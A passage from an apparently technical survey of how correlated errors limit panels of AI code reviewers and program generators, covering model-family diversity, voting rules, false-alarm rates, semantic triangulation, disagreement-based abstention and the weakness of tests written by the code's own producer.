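With both probes, mixing families made errors less correlated, but joint misses fell with the mass-mean probe and rose slightly with the logistic probe. The rise occurred because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the joint-miss rate with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, while the mass-mean rates stayed at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. Among models of similar size, mixing families did not significantly reduce joint misses with either probe.

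The lower correlation reduced joint misses only slightly because about half of them would have occurred even with independent errors. In the mass-mean comparison without the two single-model families, independent errors accounted for 4.9 of the 9.8 points within families and 5.1 of the 8.9 points across them. Mixing families reduced only the remainder, from 4.9 to 3.8 points. Joint misses varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so family names are a poor guide to how well a particular pair will work.

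Belonging to the same family had only a weak effect on Kohli's judges, too. The two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for the other pairs, and the three most similar pairs were all of judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. The average for panels of seven, including those with two judges from one family, was 2.09.

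Mixing models made a larger difference in the contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues studied. But their baseline was several programs from one model, which vary much less than the output of different models from one developer. A team that runs one model several times therefore has more to gain from adding a second model than a team that already uses two models from the same family.

### Choosing a panel by measured differences

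If family is a poor guide, a team could measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do this by compressing their text. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Let C(x) be the size of response *x* after compression, and C(xy) the size when *x* and *y* are joined and compressed together. The distance between the two responses is

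(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. Compressed together, they might take 650 bytes if they share many patterns, which gives a distance of 0.5, or 850 bytes if they share few, which gives 0.9.

Some of this distance reflects the length of the responses and the characters they contain. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, which preserves its length and characters but destroys their order. They measured the distances between the shuffled versions and used them to predict the original distances. Their diversity score is the part of the original distance that this prediction doesn't explain. A high score means that two models arrange their text more differently than expected from its length and characters.

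They then used ten separate benchmarks of questions with fixed answers to check whether models that write differently also fail differently. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy and responses similar in meaning, those with higher diversity scores tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22.

The researchers scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. They gave 72.4 correct answers per 100, compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had three votes.

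Tieman and Markou's result is similar in size to that of Gorbett and colleagues, whose fall in joint misses from 9.8% to 8.9% is also a reduction of about a tenth. Gorbett and colleagues saw the reduction with only one probe, and it disappeared among models of similar size, whereas Tieman and Markou found it across ten benchmarks after matching the panels for accuracy. Tieman and Markou also compared extremes, using the 200 most diverse panels out of half a million, so even a careful choice among current models seems to remove only a small share of the errors.

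Some of that benefit may not carry over to code review. The benchmark questions have many possible wrong answers, so members of a diverse panel can all be wrong and still split their votes, but reviewers who wrongly accept a change all give the same answer. Diversity would help if it led reviewers to be wrong on different changes, and the evidence that it does is weaker. In the diverse panels, all five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 than in the matched panels.

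A more direct approach is to measure the judges' errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases they tested, they found a replacement that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the members' deviations from human answers more varied. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, which inflates the measured gains. Their approach also needs an answer key, while the compression score needs only responses to ordinary prompts.

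A team can go too far in choosing varied models if some are much less accurate than others. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On the harder questions, the majority was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

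### Do stronger models err more alike?

If better models also make more similar errors, panels will lose value as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' errors are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

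Models from the same company agreed more often, and on the larger leaderboard so did models with the same architecture. After accounting for both factors, Kim and colleagues still found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched.

The results in the study by Nogueira and colleagues hint at the opposite, because GPT-OSS, the most reliable of the twelve models, was one of the two whose failures were least alike. One pair doesn't establish a trend, and the study left out the problems that nearly every program failed, where strong models would most often fail together.

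The two studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues ask whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues ask whether two programs fail the same tests more often than expected by chance, regardless of whether their wrong outputs match. If one program fails *F* of *T* tests and the other fails *G*, the expected number of shared failures by chance is *F*·*G*/*T*.

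Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If they are both wrong on exactly four questions and choose the same wrong option each time, the first measure is 100%. The second shows no similarity, because models that failed independently would be expected to share 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 failures. If both models fail on the same 20 questions but always choose different wrong options, the first measure is 0% and the second is at its maximum.

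The measures can therefore move in opposite directions as models improve. A strong model makes few careless mistakes, and the questions it still gets wrong may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Some may have an error in the answer key, in which case good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. Both effects would raise the first measure without making the models fail together more often.

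The first measure is useless for reviewers who accept or reject code, because two reviewers who both miss a defect have necessarily given the same wrong verdict. The second measure is therefore the one that matters. Some evidence from language tasks suggests that strong judges err on the same items, but the question is still open for code review. Kohli's panel of the best judge from each family had fewer effectively independent votes than an average panel of the same size, which Kohli attributes to the best judges making errors on the same hard items.

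### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Measuring joint misses normally requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, but Gorbett and colleagues show that some shared errors can be detected without knowing this. They give each model two opposite claims in separate prompts, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever it is.

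Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and on ten of them both models accept the false claim. On six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The check proves that both models were wrong on those six pairs, so a team without an answer key would know that the joint-miss rate is at least 6%. On the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their verdicts are consistent and look the same as those of two models that are both right.

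No refinement of the check can find those four. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would turn a shared error into a shared correct answer without changing the models' verdicts. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires an assumption or outside information about which claim is true.

The check finds some kinds of error more often than others. Using the models' written answers, it certified 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. But these models tended to answer "yes" to almost anything, which makes contradictions common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this bias, the range fell to 30% to 78%. The check works worst on models that answer consistently, which are the models a team would prefer to use.

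Gorbett and colleagues did not test the check on code, but the shipping example shows how it would work. A team could ask two reviewers, in separate prompts, whether the rule gives a member abroad free shipping and whether it makes that member pay. Reviewers who agree with anything would say yes to both questions, and the check would catch them. But if both reviewers misread the rule in the same way, they would say yes to the first question and no to the second, and the check would miss the error.

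To find the errors that remain hidden, Gorbett and colleagues suggest looking at confidence. Among the claims that both probes accepted, false ones were more common where the less certain probe was close to rejecting them. People reviewing the least certain tenth would find about 23% of those claims false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Adding a second model did not improve this ranking. The more accurate model's confidence alone worked slightly better than the lower of the two, although identifying that model requires an answer key.

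### Specialised reviewers

The panels described so far consist of general judges who all answer the same question. A team could instead give each reviewer a different job, such as looking for security holes or slow code, in the hope that they will miss different things. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) tests such a system, CodeX-Verify, which has four agents that check correctness, security, performance and style. The paper reports correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 between the agents' scores, and average accuracy rose from 32.8% with one agent to 72.4% with all four.

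These agents are sets of fixed rules that examine code without running it, not language models. The security agent searches for known dangerous commands and for text that looks like a password or access key. The performance agent counts nested loops, and the style agent checks names and documentation. The results therefore don't show whether giving several language models different instructions would make them more independent.

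The low correlations don't show independent errors either. Rajan correlated the agents' scores on all the code samples, not their mistakes on defective ones. A rule that counts loops and a rule that checks for passwords will naturally give unrelated scores. Rajan's mathematical argument for combining agents assumes that their findings are independent once we know whether the code is defective, which Rajan acknowledges the study could not verify directly.

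The rise in accuracy comes from a test of just 29 hand-written samples, where each sample is worth 3.4 points. The starting figure of 32.8% is the average of four very unequal agents:

| Agents | Accuracy on 29 samples (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 75.9 |
| Security alone | 20.7 |
| Performance alone | 17.2 |
| Style alone | 17.2 |
| Correctness and performance | 79.3 |
| All four | 72.4 |

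The correctness agent alone got 22 samples right, one more than the full panel, and the best pair got 23. The performance and style agents can't reject code on their own, which largely explains their low scores and lowers the single-agent average.

Across all 99 samples, 70 of them written by Claude, the system caught 76.1% of the defective programs but rejected half of the correct ones. Its overall accuracy was 68.7%, lower than the 71.7% that a validator would have scored by rejecting everything, since 71 of the samples were defective.

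Specialisation may still be useful because it covers more kinds of defect, but it doesn't provide the benefit of a larger vote. If only the security reviewer looks for exposed passwords, a panel of four specialists has only one opinion about passwords, however weakly their scores are correlated. The other three can't correct the security reviewer when it misses one, and in a majority vote they would overrule it when it correctly finds one. CodeX-Verify prevents the security agent from being outvoted on serious problems by rejecting any program in which it finds even one.

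## Choosing a rule for combining verdicts

A team with several reviewers has to decide how many objections it takes to reject a change. It could reject a change when any reviewer objects, when a majority object, or only when all of them do. CodeX-Verify uses the first rule for serious security problems. The choice of rule can matter more than adding another reviewer.

### Any objection, majority or unanimity

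Suppose three reviewers each catch half of all defects and wrongly reject 10% of correct changes, and their errors are independent. If one objection is enough to reject a change, a defect gets through only when all three miss it. That happens 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, so the panel catches 87.5% of defects. But a correct change passes only if nobody objects, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the panel wrongly rejects 27.1% of correct changes.

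A majority of three reviewers catches 3 × 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 50% of defects, no more than one reviewer would, but it reduces false alarms from 10% to 2.8%, just as it reduced a 10% miss rate to 2.8%. Requiring all three to object nearly eliminates false alarms but catches only one defect in eight.

Suppose all three reviewers give the same verdict on 40% of changes, as if they were one reviewer, and err independently on the rest. The errors of any two reviewers then have a correlation ρ of 0.4.

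| Rule for rejecting | Defects caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Defects caught, ρ = 0.4 | False alarms, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Any objection | 87.5% | 27.1% | 72.5% | 20.3% |
| Majority | 50% | 2.8% | 50% | 5.7% |
| All three object | 12.5% | 0.1% | 27.5% | 4.1% |

When reviewers' errors are correlated, a panel performs more like a single reviewer under every rule. Compared with a panel whose reviewers err independently, it catches fewer defects but also raises fewer false alarms under the any-objection rule, and it raises twice as many false alarms under the majority rule.

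The majority matches a single reviewer here only because each reviewer catches exactly half of the defects. With weaker reviewers, such as the *CR-Bench-v2* agents, a majority catches fewer defects than one reviewer. Three independent reviewers of that quality would catch 70% of defects under the any-objection rule.

### Findings that only one reviewer can make

The majority rule does the most harm when only one reviewer can see a defect. Suppose a change is faulty because a database column can be empty, and only one of three reviewers has access to the database's definition. That reviewer catches 80% of such defects. The other two can't see them, so each rejects these changes only as often as it rejects correct ones, 10% of the time.

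Under the any-objection rule, the panel rejects 84% of these faulty changes. Under the majority rule, it rejects 15%, almost always because another reviewer happened to object for an unrelated reason. Counting votes makes sense when reviewers have the same evidence and differ by chance. If a reviewer could not have seen the defect, their acceptance is no evidence that the defect is absent.

Whether the extra detection is worth the false alarms depends on how harmful each error is. If the three independent reviewers from the table check 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, the any-objection rule catches about 37 more defects than a majority vote and raises 219 more false alarms. It is the better rule if a missed defect is more than about 5.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 2% of changes are defective, that threshold rises to about 32 times.

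A correlation of 0.4 leaves these thresholds unchanged, because it shrinks the extra detection and the extra false alarms by the same proportion. If only the misses are correlated, the threshold for the 10% case rises from 5.8 to 9.7. A team that handles payments might accept either figure, but one that maintains an internal reporting script might not. False alarms also become more harmful as they become more frequent, because engineers who receive too many start to ignore them.

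### How common false alarms are

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites false-alarm rates ranging from 2% to 59% of correct code. These rates come from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which covers hardware design rather than ordinary software. Twelve models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of 114 specifications had one correct and one buggy module, which the models saw separately and could not run. Simulation confirmed every "correct" or "buggy" label, and 97 of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models.

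Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, while GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. At these rates, if ten of 100 modules were buggy, GPT-4.1 would reject about 63, including about 53 correct ones. The models often misapplied rules of the language or invented requirements that were not in the specification.

Mahmud also combined reviewers' verdicts. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under several rules. The figures for "either objects" follow from the other published counts.

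| Rule for rejecting | Bugs missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 alone | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 1 | 6 |
| Either objects | 1 | 7 |
| Both object | 4 | 1 |
| Follow agreement, simulate the rest | 1 | 1 |

Neither voting rule improves on both reviewers. The method in the last row does better because it uses simulation when the two models disagree. They disagreed on only 9 of the 228 modules, so this added little work. The count in that row covers the errors on which the models agreed, and assumes that simulation settles the nine disagreements correctly.

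Changing the prompt also reduced false alarms. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to trace the code's behaviour before giving a verdict, its false-alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, though its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help, because the model rarely changed a verdict it had already given.

Farrag's replication of *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which used six newer models and short Python and Java programs, produced much less alarming results. Under the original scoring, models asked for an explanation and a fix rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. Much of this apparent over-rejection came from errors in the benchmark labels. The released tests for one benchmark never ran their own assertions, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the false-alarm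 rate with that prompt fell to 5.9%, and it was 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict.

The longer prompt can still be worth its extra false alarms. For 100 programs, ten of them buggy, Farrag estimates that the prompt would add about two false alarms and supply 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. A developer can check a proposed fix faster than a bare rejection.

In both studies most reviewers missed very few bugs, so a second reviewer had little left to catch. Under the any-objection rule, three reviewers with a 3.7% false-alarm rate and independent errors would reject 10.7% of correct programs while catching almost no additional bugs. The rule is therefore a poor choice for short, self-contained code, but it may be a good one for changes to a large repository, where even the best reviewers miss most defects. Before choosing a rule, a team should measure how often its reviewers miss bugs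 and how often they reject correct programs on its own code.

### Choosing one program from many

Voting can also select a program. A model writes, say, 30 programs for the same task, and the team runs them all on the same inputs. The team groups programs with identical outputs and picks one from the largest group. This is *plurality voting* by behaviour, so the largest group need not contain more than half of the programs.

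A plurality vote works if correct programs are more common than any particular wrong behaviour. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a task where this fails. A program must replace each "?" in a string with a letter so that the letters of a second string appear in order in the result. For "a?a" and "ab", the answer is "aba". GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time, but 23% of its programs shared the same wrong behaviour. Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick a program with that behaviour.

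#### The popularity trap

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, call this kind of failure the popularity trap. They used ten small open models from five families, and each model wrote ten candidate programs per problem. They then compared different rules for selecting ten of the 100 candidates to test, counting a problem as solved if at least one of the ten passed. The consensus rule selected the candidates whose code was most similar to all the others, as measured by CodeBLEU, while the diversity rule selected candidates as unlike each other as possible.

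| Problems solved | Small Java bugs | Bugs from real Java projects | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| Ten most similar candidates | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| First candidate from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Ten most varied candidates | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| Perfect selection | 141 | 205 | 185 |

Consensus did worst on every benchmark. On the real Java bugs, it solved 25 problems when the pool contained solutions to 205.

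However, the comparison exaggerates the weakness of consensus. The ten most similar programs may be near-copies that amount to little more than one guess, while ten varied programs are closer to ten. Also, CodeBLEU compares the text and structure of code, so two programs can score as similar but behave differently. Plurality voting based on the programs' behaviour might have done better.

The diversity rule also leaves the hardest decision to the tests, because it only produces a shortlist. A team without reliable tests still wouldn't know which of the ten programs to use. Like the any-objection rule, it has the advantage of keeping a minority answer available until a more reliable method can evaluate it.

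#### Semantic triangulation

Dai and colleagues try to separate correct programs from popular mistakes by having the model rewrite the task as a related one that needs a different algorithm. They then have it generate programs for both tasks and look for pairs that fit together. If the original task is to encode a message, the related task could be to decode it, and a pair fits if decoding always recovers the message. A faulty encoder then passes only if some decoder contains the matching mistake.

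Each behaviour of the original program, right or wrong, may match only one behaviour of the related program, and vice versa. Correct programs must also match correct ones. A postcondition, a condition that a program's output must satisfy, usually lacks this property, since a lenient one accepts many different wrong programs.

The probabilities from the string task show why this can help. Two randomly chosen programs for the original task are both correct with probability 0.07² = 0.49%, and both contain the common mistake with probability 0.23² = 5.29%. Ignoring other mistakes, only 8.5% of agreeing pairs are correct. Now suppose the model solves a related task correctly 7% of the time but makes the matching mistake only 1% of the time. If we pair one program from each task, both are still correct with probability 0.49%, but both contain the matching mistake with probability 0.23 × 0.01 =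 0.23%, so about 68% of fitting pairs are correct.

The string task needs a more elaborate procedure than encoding and decoding, because it often has several valid answers. Dai and colleagues used two related tasks:

- List every valid way to fill in the first string. For "??" and "a", the list includes "aa" and "ab".
- Given the first string and a filled-in version, list every second string that would allow it. For "??" and "ab", the answers are "a", "b" and "ab".

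Whenever a program for the first task lists a filled-in string, a program for the second must list the original second string, and the reverse must also hold. One pair of programs passed this check. The researchers then required each program for the original task to give an answer that was on the list from the pair's first program. The common wrong program failed because it found no answer for "ab??e" and "abcde", although "abcde" is a valid answer. The correct program, which the model wrote only 7% of the time, passed.

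The researchers tested the method on 175 contest problems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 30 programs per problem. Programs that passed a triangulation check were 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be correct than programs that satisfied a postcondition written by the model. Translating the task into Chinese and comparing the resulting programs barely helped, which suggests that changing the algorithm matters more than changing the wording.

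If no pair fits, the tool selects nothing. The share of its selected programs that were correct was 7.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.5 to 12.6) than under a rule that selects a program only if at least half of the samples behave like it. The method used 4.9 times as many tokens as plurality voting.

In about two-thirds of its failures, the tool selected nothing although a correct program was available, mostly because the model couldn't solve the related task. Another 17% came from matching mistakes in both programs. This often happened when the model solved the inverse task by reusing a solution to the original one, so the two programs did not really use different algorithms.

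The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions about how models err, some transformation always beats plurality voting on average. The proof doesn't show that inversion is one of these transformations, so the evidence for inversion comes from the experiments. These used contest problems, and many ordinary programs are harder to invert because they store data or interact with other systems.

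### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

A team can *abstain* instead of accepting the winner of a vote. It then uses none of the programs and passes the task to a person or a stronger check. To decide when to abstain, the team needs a sign that the programs are unreliable, and disagreement among them is the easiest sign to measure.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define *incoherence* as the chance that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. If a task has one correct output for each input, at least one of two disagreeing programs must be wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error rates, so

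incoherence ≤ 2 × error rate.

If pairs of programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's average error rate on that task is at least 10%. Calculating this lower bound doesn't require an oracle. But if the programs never disagree, the bound is only zero.

The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in one collection and 66% in the other. With GPT-4o on the first collection, using fifty programs instead of ten raised detection from 72% to 81% but cost five times as much.

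Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, but this follows from their assumption that each input has only one correct output. Dai and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for tasks such as "return a positive element of the list", where two correct programs can return different elements. On such tasks, a team that abstains whenever programs disagree would discard good code.

#### Adding a second model

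Samples from one model often agree on the same mistake. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at easy contest problems where at least three of six programs were wrong, in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. When all six programs came from GLM4-9B, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these cases. The figure was 49% for Qwen3-8B, and 6% when three programs came from each model.

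They therefore measure uncertainty across both models. They group the programs by behaviour and calculate the entropy −Σ p·ln p, where *p* is each group's share of the programs. If all twelve programs behave alike, the entropy is 0. If the six from one model all behave one way and the six from the other all behave another, it is 0.69, although each model's programs alone would have an entropy of 0.

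The team then accepts a program only if the entropy is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold that let through at most 5% of wrong programs, the team accepted 40% of correct programs using Qwen3-8B alone. Adding GLM4-9B raised this share to 72%. For gpt-oss-20B, adding a Qwen model raised the share from 41% to 60%.

Partner models from other families generally helped more than those from the same family. Adding a Qwen model to gpt-oss-20B strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and correctness from −0.60 to −0.71, whereas adding Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B changed it only from −0.69 to −0.70. Some of the gain may come from the partner's own quality, since GLM4-9B alone reached −0.74, the same as when paired with Qwen3-8B.

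When a system abstains, it can pass the task to a larger model before calling a person. Wei and colleagues also built a system that tries two smaller models first and turns to a larger one when too few programs pass the public tests or the programs disagree too much. With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the larger model, the system solved 86.1% of the problems. A method that used the larger model throughout solved 87.7% but needed about three times as much computation.

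#### Voting on test answers

Majority voting can also determine a test's expected output, by running several AI-generated programs on the test's input and taking the most common result. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label tests for training a coding model. On 500 tasks with known answers, voting among four programs from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right label 89.9% of the time. Accuracy was 92.6% with two programs each from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and 92.9% with four from each.

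This is weak evidence for mixing families. Wu and colleagues did not report a vote among four Qwen programs, so Qwen may have been the better model. In another of their tests on 500 tasks from the same collection, four DeepSeek programs reached 94.4%. The two similar measurements differ by more than the gain from mixing.

### Errors that every sample shares

None of these signals can detect a mistake that all the programs share. Suppose ten programs for the shipping example all give members abroad free shipping. They agree on every input, so their incoherence and entropy are both 0 and a vote is unanimous, just as with ten correct programs. Adding a second model raises the uncertainty only if its programs implement the rule differently.

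Triangulation fails here too, because it depends on Dai and colleagues' assumption that the task description is unambiguous. The related task might be to list every kind of order that ships free. A model that misreads the rule would include orders from members abroad, and its list would match the faulty function. Using a different algorithm makes matching programming mistakes less likely, but it doesn't correct a misreading that carries over to both tasks.

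Such errors are common enough to matter. Valentin and colleagues found an average error rate of 30% on their first collection, and 19% on the tasks where the tests revealed no disagreement. On the second collection, the rates were 11% and 5%. Mahmud found the same problem among reviewers. When GPT-5.4 judged each of 228 hardware modules five times, the majority was wrong on 38 modules, and on 28 of those all five verdicts were wrong. If a team had called an engineer only when the verdicts differed, the engineer would have inspected 16 modules, including only 10 of the 38 that the majority misjudged.

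## Specifications, tests and proofs as checks outside the model

A team needs an oracle, or source of correct answers, that doesn't depend on its programs and reviewers to catch a mistake they all share. An *executable specification* states the oracle's answers in a form that lets a machine check the code against them.

### Zietsman's argument that AI review is circular

In March 2026 the independent researcher Christo Zietsman (2026) argued that teams are using AI reviewers for a job that only a specification can do. His argument has four premises:

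1. A second checker adds protection only if it fails on different code from the first.
2. A producer and a reviewer from the same model family share training data and methods, so they tend to have the same blind spots.
3. Without a separate specification, the reviewer has only the code to reason from.
4. Code shows what its author wrote, but not what the author was supposed to write.

Zietsman concludes that such a review tests the code against itself. Using a reviewer from another developer makes shared blind spots less likely, but the reviewer still has no statement of what the code should do. He therefore wants both different models and a specification.

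A reviewer knows how software normally behaves, so the claim that it has only the code is too strong. This knowledge works as an unwritten specification. For example, the reviewer doesn't need to be told that a search should find an item that is in the list. Zietsman's experiments are useful mainly because they show where this knowledge is not enough.

### Three experiments with planted bugs

Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug in each. AI reviewers examined each function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran *scenarios*, tests that state a starting situation, an action and the required result. The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments.

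The first experiment used five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. Claude, from the same family as the model that wrote the code, found all of them every time.

The second used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. At first the docstrings stated those conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. After Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral descriptions, Claude still found three of the bugs in all five runs and a fourth, in a calculation of how investors dilute a company's shares, in four runs. In every run it missed that a function interpolated interest rates linearly, although the bond market's convention is log-linear. It instead raised a concern about sorting and declared the implementation correct.

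The third experiment had four reviewers and more obscure conventions. The table shows how often each reviewer caught each bug in five runs.

| Subject of the function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Aviation fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
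| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 20 reviews mentioned the medical rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis. The fuel function swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs. Gemini objected every time, but the other three models never did, so a majority vote would have approved the function.

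Zietsman calls the results directional, not statistically significant. The experiments used planted bugs instead of a sample of natural defects, and two of the four reviewers were Anthropic models, because Amazon Q ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amazon Q caught the gas-day bug in all five runs when the code included an unused import that hinted at the answer, but no longer did so consistently after Zietsman removed the import.

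He also concedes that the scenarios had an unfair advantage because they targeted known bugs. Their perfect score therefore shows only that a test can catch the bug it was written for, not how often a team would have thought to write that test. The accident with the docstrings suggests that a reviewer can also use a rule it has in writing, so the experiments don't show that a specification has to be executable. They do show that a team can't count on a reviewer without the rule to enforce it, and that extra reviewers help only if one of them has the rule.

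### When the producer writes the tests

A test consists of an input and an expected result, and the producer can get either wrong. In the shipping example, members abroad should pay for shipping, but the producer's function lets them off. Here are two tests of that case:

```python
# Written by the producer, after the code
def test_member_abroad():
    assert ships_free(member=True, total=20, domestic=False)

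# Written by the shop, from its own rule
def test_member_abroad_pays():
    assert not ships_free(member=True, total=20, domestic=False)
```

Both tests run the same faulty line on the same input, but the producer's test passes and the shop's test fails. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that people usually judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much of the changed code they run. The producer's test looks perfect by both standards.

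Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how faulty code in a conversation affects the tests a model then writes. Five models wrote programs for tasks from three benchmarks, and the researchers kept faulty programs whose mistakes were not too obvious. They counted a fault as detected if a generated test failed on the faulty program but passed on the correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in a conversation that already contained the faulty code.

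Starting a new session did not solve the problem if the model could still see the code. Tests written from both the description and the code detected 13.2 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. They did only 1.9 points better than tests written from the code alone, so the models evidently made little use of the description once they had the code. Asking them to reason first, or to check their tests afterwards, did not close the gap. When asked to check its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

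The tests written without the code often triggered the fault less frequently than the others, but they detected more faults because their expected answers were more often right. This suggests that most of the harm from seeing the code comes through wrong expected answers, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not grade those answers directly. Even the better figure of 25% is low, partly because the researchers chose the faults that were hardest to expose. Zhao and colleagues counted individual tests and found that only 2.98% of those written from buggy code exposed the bug.

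#### Tests that favour model-like errors

Models can also choose test inputs that miss bugs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, had three models write 50 tests for each of a large set of contest problems, then ran the tests on wrong programs that people had submitted. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of these programs, and they caught every known wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own errors were much more alike than the human errors, which varied widely. Tests built mainly from model output missed human bugs far more often than model bugs.

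The models' solutions also did substantially better on the models' own tests than on a contest site's official tests. This matters even to a team that checks only AI-written code and might accept tests suited to model-like errors. Ma and colleagues then took AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. LiveCodeBench takes its expected outputs from a trusted solution, so the weakness was in its test inputs.

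Writing more tests of the same kind helps less and less, as with adding similar reviewers. If one test catches a wrong program with probability *p*, and the correlation between tests is ρ, the chance that any test catches it levels off at roughly

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

With a *p* of 10% and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 65%, however many tests the model writes.

#### What happens when agents trust their own tests

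To study longer projects, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, each building on the code left from the one before. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. On average, the final code passed all the hidden tests in 51% of the series. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

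Another agent's opinion was a poor substitute for an outside check. When agents judged whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling the agent once after each failed request that verification had failed, and letting it attempt one repair, raised the completion rate from 51% to 59%. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested further, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details.

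### Sources of an outside answer

A team can get the missing answer from several sources, which differ in what a pass establishes and what the team still has to trust.

| Source of the answer | What a pass establishes | What the team takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | The code gives the stated results in the listed cases | The person's answers, and the behaviour of the code in all other cases |
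| An older implementation | Old and new code agree on the inputs tried | The old behaviour is correct and still wanted |
| Properties that must hold for all inputs | A tool found no violation among the inputs it generated | The properties rule out the errors that matter |
| Static rules | The code contains none of the forbidden patterns that the tool can recognise | The list of rules is right and long enough |
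| A machine-checked proof | The code meets a formal specification on every input | The formal specification, the proof checker and the assumptions about the system that runs the code |

#### Examples and older programs

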